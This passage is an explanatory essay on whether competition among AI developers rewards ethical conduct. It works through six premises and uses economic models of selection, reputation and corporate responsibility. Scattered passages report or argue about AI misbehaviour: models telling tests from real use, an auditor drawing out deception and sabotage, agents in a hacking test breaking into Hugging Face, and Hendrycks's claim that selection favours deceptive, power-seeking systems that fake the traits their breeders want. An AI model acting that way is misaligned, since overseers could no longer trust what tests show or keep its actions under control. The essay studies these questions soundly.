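# Do markets reward ethical AI developers? The selection argument and its weaknesses

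## The argument and its premises

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which can write text and software, answer questions and do many other tasks. These companies compete for customers, staff and investors. They differ in how long they test a model before release, how openly they report its faults and which uses they refuse. The selection argument claims that competition will increase the share of AI development done ethically, either because ethical conduct is itself an advantage or because someone outside the company rewards it. Ethical conduct here means avoiding harm or wrong to others beyond what law and immediate profit require, so obeying the law and fixing bugs that customers complain about do not count. For an AI developer, it includes safety work, honesty and refusing harmful uses.

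"Ethical selection" is not an established term. People who hold the idea speak of the business case for ethics, as Smiley does in *Do we need a business case for ethical AI?*, or present safety as a selling point. The Decision Lab's *Ethical AI as a Market Differentiator* makes that pitch for chatbots, and a recorded CITI Program discussion makes it for technology in general. Anthropic calls its version the race to the top, the hope that a safe and successful developer will lead its rivals to adopt its safety practices.

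### A refused contract

Suppose an interior ministry offers an AI developer $40 million a year to adapt its model to identify, from phone records, which officials talk to journalists. The work is legal there and profitable. The developer refuses, and a rival of the same size takes the contract. Newspapers report the story. Hospitals, law firms and publishers have confidential records of their own and would rather not give them to a company that helps unmask sources, so they move $60 million a year of business from the rival to the developer that refused. A few of the rival's engineers follow. With the extra money and staff, the developer trains a better model, wins customers who never read about the ministry, and keeps growing.

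The rival can keep the contract and shrink, or drop it and win back some of its customers. If it shrinks, the industry has changed through market selection, in which some firms grow faster than others without any firm changing its practices. If it drops the contract, the industry has changed through copying, in which firms adopt a rival's practice. Much of the argument's appeal is that neither route requires anyone at the rival to become more ethical. Both rely on the pursuit of revenue, which critics blame for careless AI development. The story is invented, though Anthropic's app did rise to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused demands from the Pentagon in 2026, according to an Axios report summarised in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

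The developer in the story has an earned advantage, a gain that ethical conduct brings by itself because customers, staff, investors or partners prefer it. Considine (2025) argues in *Good by Design, Not Force* that users stay longer with a company they trust, mission-minded investors seek it out, and public anger makes a careless company correct itself within weeks. He cites surveys in which as many as 62% of consumers say they stay loyal to a brand they trust, and 70%, on average across 25 countries, say they buy from brands that reflect their principles. These self-reports are weak evidence of what people actually buy.

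Even if the hospitals had not cared, the developer could still have benefited. A government might reserve its own AI purchases for companies that turn such contracts down, or a chip maker might move those companies up its waiting list. Either would be a conferred advantage, which is a gain that a government, supplier or other outside party deliberately attaches to ethical conduct.

### The economics in everyday terms

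A driver who buys a car with weak brakes finds out, complains and warns friends, so car makers compete on brakes. The driver hardly notices the exhaust, which people living along the road breathe in. The exhaust is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. AI can harm both customers and third parties. A chatbot that invents a court ruling harms the lawyer who pays to use it, while a model that helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers harms patients who never bought anything.

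This difference matters because buyers have a selfish reason to punish harm to themselves but none to punish harm to others. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gave an example of each in a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) introduced. She said that safety and business had until recently been "100% in alignment", because the businesses that supply most of Anthropic's revenue do not want a model that harms them by making things up or behaving unpredictably. The two came into tension, she said, when Anthropic held back its Mythos-class model for fear of cyberattacks and customers wanted access at once. She described the tension as one about timing, but it was also about who benefits, since the delay protected everyone whose software still needed patching, whether or not they were customers.

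Buyers cannot reward a quality they have no way to check. An egg from a caged hen looks and tastes much like an egg from a hen that roamed a field, so buyers cannot tell how the hen was treated, even by eating the egg. The hen's treatment is a hidden quality, meaning a feature of a product or firm that buyers cannot check even after the purchase. The thoroughness of an AI developer's safety testing is also a hidden quality. The developer itself may only partly know what its models can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who led an international review of AI safety by more than 100 experts, found that models more commonly distinguish tests from real use than they did a year earlier, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release.

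Good conduct also tends to require giving something up. The safety cost is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer; people in the field often call it the alignment tax or safety tax. MITRE's *How Can Ethics Make Better AI Products?* emphasizes time, because a company in a hurry has less of it for testing and for acting on the results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two examples in a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. By the company's own account, it delayed the first version of its model Claude by roughly six months, just before OpenAI's ChatGPT appeared, and it paid a team to study the inner workings of models for about four years in which the work had no commercial value. Anthropic published that research for others to use, so part of the benefit went to its competitors.

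Somebody has to bear the cost of safety. The only bakery in a village can charge a little extra and give its unsold bread to the poor, but a bakery competing with nine others on the same street, all selling close to cost, cannot do so for long. The village bakery earns what economists call rent, which is profit above what a firm needs to stay in business, and it can use that rent to pay for conduct that earns nothing. At a young AI company, patient investors can pay for such conduct for a while.

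### The six premises

The selection argument needs six things to be true.

1. Developers differ in ethical conduct.
2. Ethical conduct brings an advantage, earned or conferred.
3. The advantage makes the ethical developer grow faster or makes rivals copy it.
4. The advantage follows conduct and not its appearance.
5. The conduct survives the firm's growth.
6. All this happens before serious harm occurs.

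Any one of the six premises can fail while the other five hold, as small changes to the story of the ministry's contract show.

If both developers accept the ministry's money, the hospitals have nobody to move to. Premise 1 is still the safest of the six. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, builds on it when he writes that AI's risks depend heavily on its developers' choices. In Impink's (2024) survey of AI start-ups, mainly in Europe and the United States, 59% of the 376 respondents had ethical principles for AI. Only 8% of the firms he approached replied, and firms with principles may have been more likely to reply. For the large developers, Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, cites results from Petri, an automated auditor that tries to draw deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour out of a model, with a separate model scoring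 the exchange. Misbehaviour fell during 2025 in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but xAI, he writes, "is a different story altogether".

Premise 2 fails if the hospitals read the story and don't act on it. The developer has then given up $40 million a year to its rival. Some executives seem to expect this kind of market. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would drop some restrictions for adults and allow emotional relationships and erotic content. The Decision Lab took this as a sign that many AI executives see looser safeguards as good for business.

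Even a real advantage may not change the industry. Suppose the developer collects its $60 million but cannot find the chips and engineers to expand, while the rival has enough other contracts that it sees no reason to change. Premise 3 would then fail, even though the developer profited from ethical conduct. Speed also matters to this premise. Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, according to *Don't rely on a race to the top*.

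The rival could instead publish an ethics charter, appoint an advisory board and move the ministry's contract to a subsidiary with another name. The hospitals, which cannot look inside either company, would then sign with the rival. In this version, buyers care about ethics and pay for it, but their money goes to the wrong firm. Hidden qualities threaten Premise 4 most. In Impink's survey, 59% of respondents had principles, but fewer than half had considered diversity when they selected their data. That is only one practice, but it shows how firms can have written principles that they don't fully follow.

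Premise 5 concerns how success affects the winner. Suppose that ten years later, the developer that refused $40 million has thousands of staff and shareholders who expect growth. Another ministry offers $4 billion, and this time the developer accepts, because it has changed since competition selected it. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas programme, interprets OpenAI's history this way, saying that it began as a non-profit, created a for-profit subsidiary once large sums came within reach, and lost nearly half its safety staff. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his own company, Anthropic, is also under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes this harder, Fortune (2026) reported.

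The last premise is that selection works quickly enough to prevent harm. The hospitals may move, the developer may grow and stay honest, and the rival may give in after eight years, but that is too late if the tool exposed its first source in year two. Bengio and colleagues describe some AI risks as already materialising, with documented harms. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skill, worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers collaborate. The selection argument also concerns market share, which is the wrong measure for some harms. If a single careless developer with a twentieth of the market can cause a catastrophe, ethical conduct by the rest does not prevent it. *Don't rely on a race to the top* likewise distinguishes "creating pressure to be safer" from "making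 sure nobody acts unsafely".

Six premises can each be likely and still be unlikely to all be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are not independent (a very large advantage under premise 2 would speed up the growth in premise 3 and so support premise 6) and most of them can be true to different degrees.

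Premises 2, 4 and 5 are more likely to hold if a government confers the advantage, because it can set the size of the reward, send inspectors where customers cannot go, and withdraw the reward if the developer's conduct lapses. The argument then depends on that government's competence and motives.

### Three claims it is confused with

The selection argument requires only that some ethical conduct bring in more than it costs, so other ethical conduct can still lose money. The stronger claim that ethical conduct is always profitable would undermine the argument, because if the profit were also visible, every profit-seeking developer would adopt such conduct and premise 1 would fail. Considine comes close to the stronger claim in holding that the market will almost always reward ethical design in the long term. One of Smiley's readers argues instead that companies can put ethics first only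 if it makes business sense, because otherwise they will not survive. That is true of the bakery with nine competitors, but the only bakery in a village has more freedom.

The argument also does not imply that markets need no regulation. Considine believes they need none, but for separate reasons, namely that law lags behind technology and that incumbents shape it to keep smaller firms out. He could be right about that even if customers never rewarded ethical conduct. Other supporters of the selection argument want regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei has championed both regulation and the race to the top, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* records his hope that the company's voluntary limits on releasing models would eventually inspire binding rules. By September 2026 he was calling regulation of all the leading US developers the most effective way to slow the field. The American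 Conservative objected, much as Considine might, that this would favour Anthropic and other incumbents. Regulation and selection are hard to separate in any case, since a government that gives ethical developers an advantage will usually do it through a rule.

People also confuse the argument with the view that an ethical firm is right to compete even if nobody follows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the reasoning behind that view, which is that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. The view concerns what one firm should do, and it could be correct even if no rival ever changes. It resembles the replacement argument ("if I refuse, someone else will do it"), which people use to excuse unethical trade. One critic of the essay asked which less cautious actors Anthropic had in mind. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, thinks the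 two positions are in tension. The faster a safety-minded developer scales, the more its case depends on rivals copying it, but he thinks their incentive to copy weakens as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue.

### Supporters and doubters

Company leaders, who have a stake in the matter, are the argument's most prominent supporters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic aims to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. Free-market writers such as Considine reach a similar conclusion from a general trust in competition. Rinehart argues that the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives for better alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. His evidence is that models' Petri scores have improved, but those scores may overstate how well aligned the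 models are if models increasingly recognise tests. He acknowledges that the trend may not last.

Some alignment researchers make a narrower case. *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment* argues that solving alignment is the way to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. A commenter on the essay agreed that some safety problems must be solved before developers can sell anything, but doubted that the market gives developers a reason to work on the more speculative ones.

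Karpf (2026), one of the doubters, calls the present race for market share and investors' money a recipe for the worst possible outcomes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and wants regulation to change what the market rewards. Ethics Unwrapped argues that incentives overwhelm moral restraint at every level, from researchers who fear a competitor will publish first to states that want the jobs. Amodei himself concedes that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and he now holds that investing in safety is not enough unless developers also slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Few think one company can do that alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort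 to develop the means of slowing down together.

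## How market selection works and what it requires

Economists first used the idea that competition selects firms when they were arguing about how managers think. Textbooks assumed that firms choose whatever earns the most profit, but critics objected that managers seldom know enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that economists could predict how an industry would change without knowing what its managers knew or wanted. Firms that lose money disappear, and the profitable ones survive whether their managers were clever or lucky.

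He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who drive out of Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict that everyone still moving after a while will be on it, although nobody chose it for the petrol. If the petrol then moves to another road, some stranded travellers can set off again, and traffic shifts though no traveller has changed course. In the selection argument, the petrol is customers' money, which may be on the careful developer's road or the careless one's. An outside party that gives a developer an advantage is like someone moving the petrol stations.

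In another of his examples, wages rise and every manager tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. They may all be telling the truth. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and market selection reduces the industry's use of labour without any firm copying another.

### How strict the test is

Alchian argued that to survive, a firm has to make some profit, which means doing better than its actual competitors, but it need not make the largest profit possible. Many readers took him to mean something stronger. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, summarises his argument as the claim that only firms that maximise profit survive in the long run. That is closer to Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, because those that come close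 to doing so gain the resources to expand and the others lose them. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), Clément Levallois's history of Alchian's article, notes that evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both claim the article as their own.

The two versions have different consequences for a developer that spends 5% of its revenue on safety research that brings in no income. If only profit-maximisers survive, competition will eventually eliminate the developer or force it to cut that budget. Under Alchian's test, the developer can continue as long as it covers its costs, so it can pay for good conduct out of spare profit. But survival alone doesn't satisfy premise 3 of the selection argument, which is that the advantage makes the ethical developer grow faster or makes rivals copy it. The stricter version can also favour good conduct where bad conduct is expensive,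 which is why some economists expected competition to drive out employers who discriminate.

In the 1960s the economist Sidney Winter objected that profit alone does not make selection work. Suppose a baker prospers because he happened to buy flour just before its price rose. He has no habit that would make him prosper next year, and other bakers have nothing to learn from him. Now suppose he bakes better bread than anyone else but spends the profit on a house. His method's share of the town's bread stays the same. Selection therefore works only if firms keep the traits that made them profitable and profitable firms expand. Winter added that weak competition puts only weak pressure on firms.

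AI developers may fail both of his conditions. A company's board can quickly rewrite its safety policy, and AI companies have already loosened some of their published commitments. Growth does not have to follow profit either, because a developer whose investors cover its losses can outgrow a profitable rival for years. In that case, which developers grow depends largely on what investors expect, and they may expect safety to raise profits or to reduce them.

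Luck makes it hard to tell which traits a market rewards, even when selection is working. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and someone who saw only those pairs might think the leaders were skilled. Alchian concluded that a firm's long survival does not prove good management unless we know how many firms started and how large their gambles were. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and each has made a few enormous bets, so one careful developer's success is weak evidence that its care was the cause.

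In Alchian's scheme, imitation was the counterpart of heredity, since firms look for what successful firms have in common and adopt it. A rival studying a prosperous, careful developer sees a safety team, a pricing policy, a contract for chips and a talented head of research, and has to guess which to imitate. It may guess wrong, or copy badly and stumble on something better, which Alchian thought was one source of innovation.

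Firms also can't rely on trial and error to find the best policy. Alchian compared them to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. Suppose a little extra caution loses a developer some impatient customers, while a great deal more would win over every hospital in the country. A developer that moves in small steps would notice the first loss and return to its old policy.

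### Profit and efficiency

Economists testing whether markets select the best firms usually measured productivity, or output per unit of input. A later review, *Firm Dynamics and Productivity*, reports that studies commonly find that firms with high productivity for their industry are more likely to survive and grow. But most of the underlying data record output in money, and a firm can have high sales because it makes a lot or because it charges a lot.

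Suppose two concrete plants use the same labour, machines and materials. One produces 110 tonnes and sells them at $90 a tonne, for $9,900. The other produces 100 tonnes and sells them at $105 a tonne, for $10,500. The second plant looks more productive when output is measured in dollars, although it makes less concrete from the same inputs. It may be able to charge more because it is closer to the building sites, or because builders have dealt with it for years.

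*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) distinguishes physical productivity from revenue productivity by using separate data on quantities and prices. It uses US census records from 1977 to 1997 for plants in eleven industries with nearly uniform products, including concrete, white bread and ice. Physically efficient plants tended to charge less, so revenue-based measures hid part of their efficiency. New plants also charged less than established ones, which had made them look less efficient than they were. Efficiency and strong demand both helped plants survive, but demand mattered more. Earlier studies had understated both effects by mixing them together.

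So markets select on profitability, and efficiency is only part of that. This helps the selection argument, because a developer that spends more on safety can still win if enough buyers prefer it. If demand can outweigh efficiency even in bread and ice, it could also do so in AI, where products differ more. But the study did not measure ethics, and the demand that keeps a plant in business may come from its location or its customers' habits. A careless developer whose software most offices already use would benefit from that kind of demand.

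### How quickly shares change

Suppose an ethical developer has 20% of the market and its rivals together have 80%. Each year its growth factor (this year's revenue divided by last year's) is 1.1 times theirs. If the rivals grow by 20%, a factor of 1.2, the ethical developer grows by 32%, a factor of 1.32. The growth of the market as a whole drops out of the calculation, because shares depend only on the ratio of the developer's revenue to its rivals'. That ratio starts at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and rises by a tenth each year:

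ratio after t years = 0.25 × 1.1ᵗ

The developer has half the market when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 4 / ln 1.1, or about 14.5 years. It has 90% when the ratio reaches 9, after about 38 years. The table gives the same calculation for other advantages.

| Ethical developer's growth factor, relative to rivals' | Years from 20% to 50% of the market | Years from 20% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 70 | 181 |
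| 1.1 | 14.5 | 38 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |

The developer's starting share also matters. If it began with 5% of the market and had the 1.1 advantage, it would need about 31 years to reach half.

Premise 6, that all this happens before serious harm occurs, therefore depends heavily on the size of the advantage. Shareholders would welcome an advantage of 1.1, but a developer that began with it in late 2026 would not have half the market until 2041. Market share also understates the exposure to harm in the meantime. If the rivals grow by 20% a year, their revenue is about 14 times as large after 14.5 years, even though their share has fallen from 80% to 50%. There would then be far more careless AI development than at the start.

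An advantage of 2 would solve most of this problem, and in a young market it is possible. It means that if the rivals grow by 50% in a year, the ethical developer has to triple its revenue. Keeping that up for five years is much harder, because the customers who care most about conduct will probably move first and each later group will need more persuading. In the story of the ministry's contract, the customers who leave the rival move only once, so the ethical developer's share rises only once. After that, both companies may grow at the same rate, unless the developer turns the extra money into something that keeps attracting customers, such as a better model.

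### Selection and change within firms

The calculation so far assumes that the ethical developer stays ethical and its rivals stay as they are. In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that drops this assumption. It applies to any population whose members have a measurable trait and grow at different rates. For firms, it says in words:

change in average conduct = effect of selection + effect of changes within firms

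In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a firm's conduct score, w is its growth factor, and a bar marks an average weighted by market share. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between growth and conduct, which is positive when firms with higher scores grow faster. Δz is the change in a firm's own score over the year, and the E term is the average of these changes, each multiplied by the firm's growth factor and weighted by its market share. Market selection is the covariance term, while the E term includes copying and any decline in a firm's standards.

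Suppose firm A has a conduct score of 0.8, a market share of 0.2 and a growth factor of 1.10. Firm B has a score of 0.4, a share of 0.8 and a growth factor of 1.00. Average conduct starts at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the average growth factor is 0.2 × 1.10 + 0.8 × 1.00 = 1.02. After a year, A's share is 0.22 / 1.02, or about 21.6%. If neither firm's conduct score has changed, average conduct is now about 0.486, so selection has added roughly 0.006.

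If A's score slips by 0.05 during the same year, from 0.80 to 0.75, its share still rises to 21.6%, so the slip lowers the average by 0.216 × 0.05, or about 0.011. That is more than selection added, and the average falls by about 0.0045. The industry has become less ethical even though the more ethical firm gained on its rival. Any slip by A of more than about 0.03 would have this result, so even a small failure of premise 5 (that the conduct survives the firm's growth) can undo a year of selection.

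Copying can have just as large an effect in the other direction. If A's score holds steady and B raises its score by only 0.008, the average rises as much as it does from a whole year of selection. If B closes a tenth of the gap, by moving from 0.40 to 0.44, the average rises five times as much. B's small improvements have such a large effect because they apply to 80% of the market at once.

These scores are invented, and there is no agreed scale for the conduct of AI developers. The equation also doesn't show why a firm grows. Firm A may be growing because it bought its chips early. The covariance would still be positive for the year, but that would give no reason to expect the same next year. Premise 2, that ethical conduct brings an advantage, therefore needs separate evidence.

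### What sets the direction

The Price equation doesn't require the covariance to be positive. If firms with worse conduct grow faster, selection lowers average conduct just as steadily. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will push in that direction, though he was writing about AI systems, not the companies that build them.

Hendrycks's argument uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three, since there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the ones that do well. He expected companies and governments under competitive pressure to give AI systems more and more decisions to make, and to adopt whichever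 systems get results. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will sometimes outperform the first. Over many generations, he concluded, the most successful systems will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly constrained by morality. He called such systems selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. On his account, if one developer builds a well-behaved system, someone else's less scrupulous system will outcompete it.

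The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Dogs vary, pups resemble their parents, and some dogs have more pups than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people chose which dogs would breed and often killed those that bit. They argue that selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, and that Hendrycks starts from a definition that covers both blind and deliberate selection but draws predictions that hold only for blind selection. When they wrote, people still decided which AI systems to develop and release, and selfishness will be a handicap as long as people select for docility.

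Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that competition might lead companies to breed selfish systems unintentionally, and answer it with the examples of two older technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although early critics expected competition to lower its safety standards. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not make a technology more dangerous if consumers want safety, or if regulation and liability law require it.

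That is a demanding condition. Airline passengers, like drivers, want safety because their own lives depend on it. Most people who buy electricity from a reactor don't live near it, so they don't have that reason to care how well it is built, and strict regulation provides the pressure for safety instead. Of the two cases, only aviation gives much support to the idea of an earned advantage, and even there Boudry and Friederich attribute part of the progress to regulation.

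They also concede that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill efficiently while keeping full control over which ones it copied. The ministry's tool for unmasking journalists' sources would be docile because it would do what its owner asked, but the people it harmed would have had no part in selecting it. Ethical conduct has to protect them as well as the buyer, which docility doesn't ensure.

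A further objection is that a clever system could work out which traits its breeders want and fake them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already have to be selfish to deceive its breeders for selfish ends, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to produce selfishness, they say, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without its designers noticing and correcting it, and they know of no good reason to expect that. This is a fair reply about the origin of selfishness, but it is less reassuring about safety, because breeders can select only for behaviour they observe. If models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as the review led by Bengio and Clare reported, selection will favour good behaviour in tests, which may or may not carry over to real use.

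The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems which copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power would probably evolve as Hendrycks fears, and that this would be gravely dangerous. They reject the claim that ordinary market competition already amounts to the same thing. Their argument is stronger on that point, because competition by itself favours neither good nor bad behaviour. But their examples of safe outcomes all involve a buyer or a regulator who wanted safety and could recognise it.

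### From AI systems to the companies that build them

Customers, investors, suppliers and governments set the direction of selection among AI companies, as breeders do among dogs, and the companies that grow will be those that suit them. Hendrycks's point about options also applies. A developer willing to take either the ministry's contract or the hospitals' has more options than one that refuses the ministry, and it will do better unless somebody makes the refusal worth more than the contract.

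Companies inherit traits less reliably than AI models do, because a developer can copy a model exactly but no one can copy a company that way. A company's conduct depends on staff who leave, rules that boards amend and founders who retire, so it meets Winter's condition of stable traits less well. Companies also borrow traits from competitors as well as keeping their own. Boudry and Friederich point out that such borrowing mixes lines of descent and weakens natural selection as an explanation. In the AI industry, copying may therefore matter more than differences in growth, as it did in the example with firms A and B. There are also few AI companies, and they have competed for only a few rounds, so selection has had little chance to act and luck has a large effect on the outcome.

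Customers also have less control over AI companies than breeders have over animals. Boudry and Friederich count animals as domesticated when people control their breeding, and they note that house cats are often thought incompletely domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI companies are more like the cats, since they raise their own money, hire one another's staff, advertise to the customers who are supposed to judge them and lobby the governments that might restrain them. A breeder can stop a dog that bites from having pups, but a hospital that leaves a careless developer withdraws only its own fees, which the ministry can replace.

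## How ethical conduct can pay

Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a company's only social responsibility is to make money within the law and ordinary ethical custom. On his view, managers who cut emissions more than the law requires are spending other people's money, and their firms will have higher costs than firms that don't. If he was right, premise 2 of the selection argument (that ethical conduct brings an advantage) fails wherever competition is strong. The economist Robert Frank replied in *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive in a Competitive Environment?* (1996) that a responsible firm can recover its extra costs because employees, customers and other firms will deal with it on better terms.

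### Trust where contracts fail

Frank's reply relies on commitment problems, where people would gain if they could bind themselves not to exploit someone later. Suppose a workshop could make a part that fits only one manufacturer's machines, but would first have to spend $1 million on tools useless for anything else. Once the workshop has spent the money, the manufacturer can demand a lower price, and the workshop will have to accept anything that covers its running costs. No contract can rule out every pretext for reopening the price. The workshop will therefore refuse the order or charge extra for the risk, unless it trusts the manufacturer not to force the price down later. A trusted manufacturer gets parts that less trusted rivals cannot, or pays less for them.

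Employees and customers face similar risks. A young engineer may accept low pay for three years in return for a promised share of later profits, which the company will be tempted to withhold once the work is done. A homeowner cannot see what a roofer has put under the tiles. If they expect to be cheated, the engineer will turn down the job and the homeowner will not hire the roofer, so both businesses would gain from being trusted.

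Frank also thinks that many people have come to prefer dealing with responsible firms, even when they know their own purchases are too small to affect the outcomes they care about. This preference is especially important to the selection argument because it can reward a firm for how it treats outsiders, whereas the trust of suppliers, staff and customers mostly rewards a firm for how it treats those groups. A cigarette company could keep every promise to its tobacco growers and still sell a product that kills people.

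Unscrupulous firms can solve some commitment problems too, for instance by offering guarantees or building a reputation for quality. An ethical firm therefore has an advantage only where self-interest alone would not keep a firm honest.

### What keeps a selfish firm honest

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981) and Carl Shapiro (1983) worked out when a firm that cares only about profit will keep its promises about quality. A simple version of their models captures the main idea. A unit of the product costs cH to make well and cL to make badly, and buyers cannot tell which they are getting when they pay. The firm's margin, m, is the price minus cH.

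A firm that cheats for one period saves cH − cL on each unit. There is a probability d that buyers find out, in which case they all leave for good and the firm loses its margin in every later period. At an interest rate of r per period, a permanent income of m is worth m / r today. (At 10%, for example, $10 in the bank pays $1 a year forever.) The expected loss from cheating is therefore d × m / r, and honesty pays if this is at least as large as the saving:

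d × m / r ≥ cH − cL

Rearranging gives the smallest margin that keeps the firm honest:

m ≥ r(cH − cL) / d

Suppose the good version costs $100 to make, the bad version costs $80, and the interest rate is 10%. If buyers always discover cheating, a margin of $2 is enough to deter it. With a 10% chance of discovery in each period, the margin has to be $20. With a 2% chance, it has to be $100, so buyers must pay $200 for the good version.

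The condition holds only if buyers pay more than honest production costs. If competition pushes the price down to that cost, $100, the firm has no future profit to lose and will cheat even if buyers are sure to find out. A firm that may not survive for long also cares less about future profit, which has the same effect as a higher interest rate. At a 50% interest rate, the margin needed with a 10% chance of detection rises from $20 to $100. If a scandal drives away only a quarter of customers, the margin has to be four times as large as it would if they all left. Customers may be especially likely to stay when the harm falls on other people.

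An honest firm can earn a high margin without being unusually profitable over its lifetime. In Shapiro's model, a new firm has to sell good products at a low price until buyers learn to trust it, and its later margin repays those early losses. In the example with a 10% chance of detection, a margin of $20 per period is worth $200 today, so firms would accept losses of up to $200 per customer to earn that trust. Klein and Leffler thought firms would compete the profit away by spending on their brands. Either way, the margin may only repay what the reputation cost, leaving no spare profit for other good conduct or faster growth.

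The condition also shows where scruples are most valuable. As d approaches zero, the margin that would keep a selfish firm honest becomes impossibly large, so buyers should not trust such a firm to deliver quality they cannot see. A firm whose managers would be honest anyway could offer that quality, which its selfish rivals cannot credibly promise, at a much lower price. Frank's argument is strongest here. But buyers would have to recognise the honest managers by something other than the product, and a dishonest firm has a strong incentive to imitate whatever signs they look for.

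### Customers

Surveys suggest that many customers would pay for ethical conduct, though evidence from real purchases is more useful. *Economic Perspectives on Corporate Social Responsibility* (Kitzmueller and Shimshack, 2012) cites a survey in which 70% of British consumers said they would pay more for a product they saw as ethically superior. (Corporate social responsibility, or CSR, is the usual academic term for company conduct that goes beyond what the law requires.)

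In a well-known experiment published in 2015, Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira varied the labels on the two most popular coffees at a US grocery chain. Some shoppers saw a Fair Trade label, which certifies that the growers received better terms, while others saw a generic label. Sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. Since the growers' treatment doesn't affect how the coffee tastes, this is good evidence that some customers will reward a firm for how it treats other people.

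The researchers then raised the prices of the labelled coffees. Sales of the more expensive one held steady after an 8% increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% after a 9% increase. The store's revenue would have risen by about 8% on the more expensive coffee and fallen by about 24% on the cheaper one. Some shoppers were therefore willing to pay more for ethical sourcing, while many buyers of the cheaper coffee wanted it only if it cost them nothing extra.

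Even the premium on the expensive coffee would not keep every producer honest. In the earlier example, a margin of $8 on a product that costs $100 to make would deter cheating only if cheating had at least a 25% chance of being detected in each period. Shoppers can almost never find out for themselves how a coffee grower was paid, so they depend on the labelling organisation to inspect producers and withdraw its certificate from those that cheat.

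Kitzmueller and Shimshack also describe a competitive market where only some buyers care about ethical conduct. Responsible firms charge more and serve those buyers, ordinary firms charge less and serve the rest, and both kinds are equally profitable. If a fifth of buyers will pay the premium, responsible firms get and keep about a fifth of the market. Ethical conduct then pays for itself, as premise 2 requires, but premise 3 requires responsible firms to grow faster than the others, and here they don't. Their share will rise only if more buyers start to care or the conduct becomes cheaper.

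Buyers who care about ethical conduct also pay for less of it than they would if they decided together. If a cleaner factory benefits a million people who care about clean air, each of them would prefer the other 999,999 to pay for it. The extra they are willing to pay therefore understates what the cleaner air is worth to them.

### Staff

Kitzmueller and Shimshack reviewed the evidence in 2012 and found consistent support for the idea that consumers reward responsible firms, but only limited support for the idea that staff or shareholders do. The evidence on staff has since improved because researchers have run experiments with real jobs.

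The first experiment in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) used a fictitious company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for a few cents. Burbano offered workers a one-minute job interpreting an image. All but a control group read about the company's charitable giving. Workers then marked which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept. Burbano drew a payment at random and gave the job only to people who had accepted that amount, so nobody could gain by exaggerating the pay they required.

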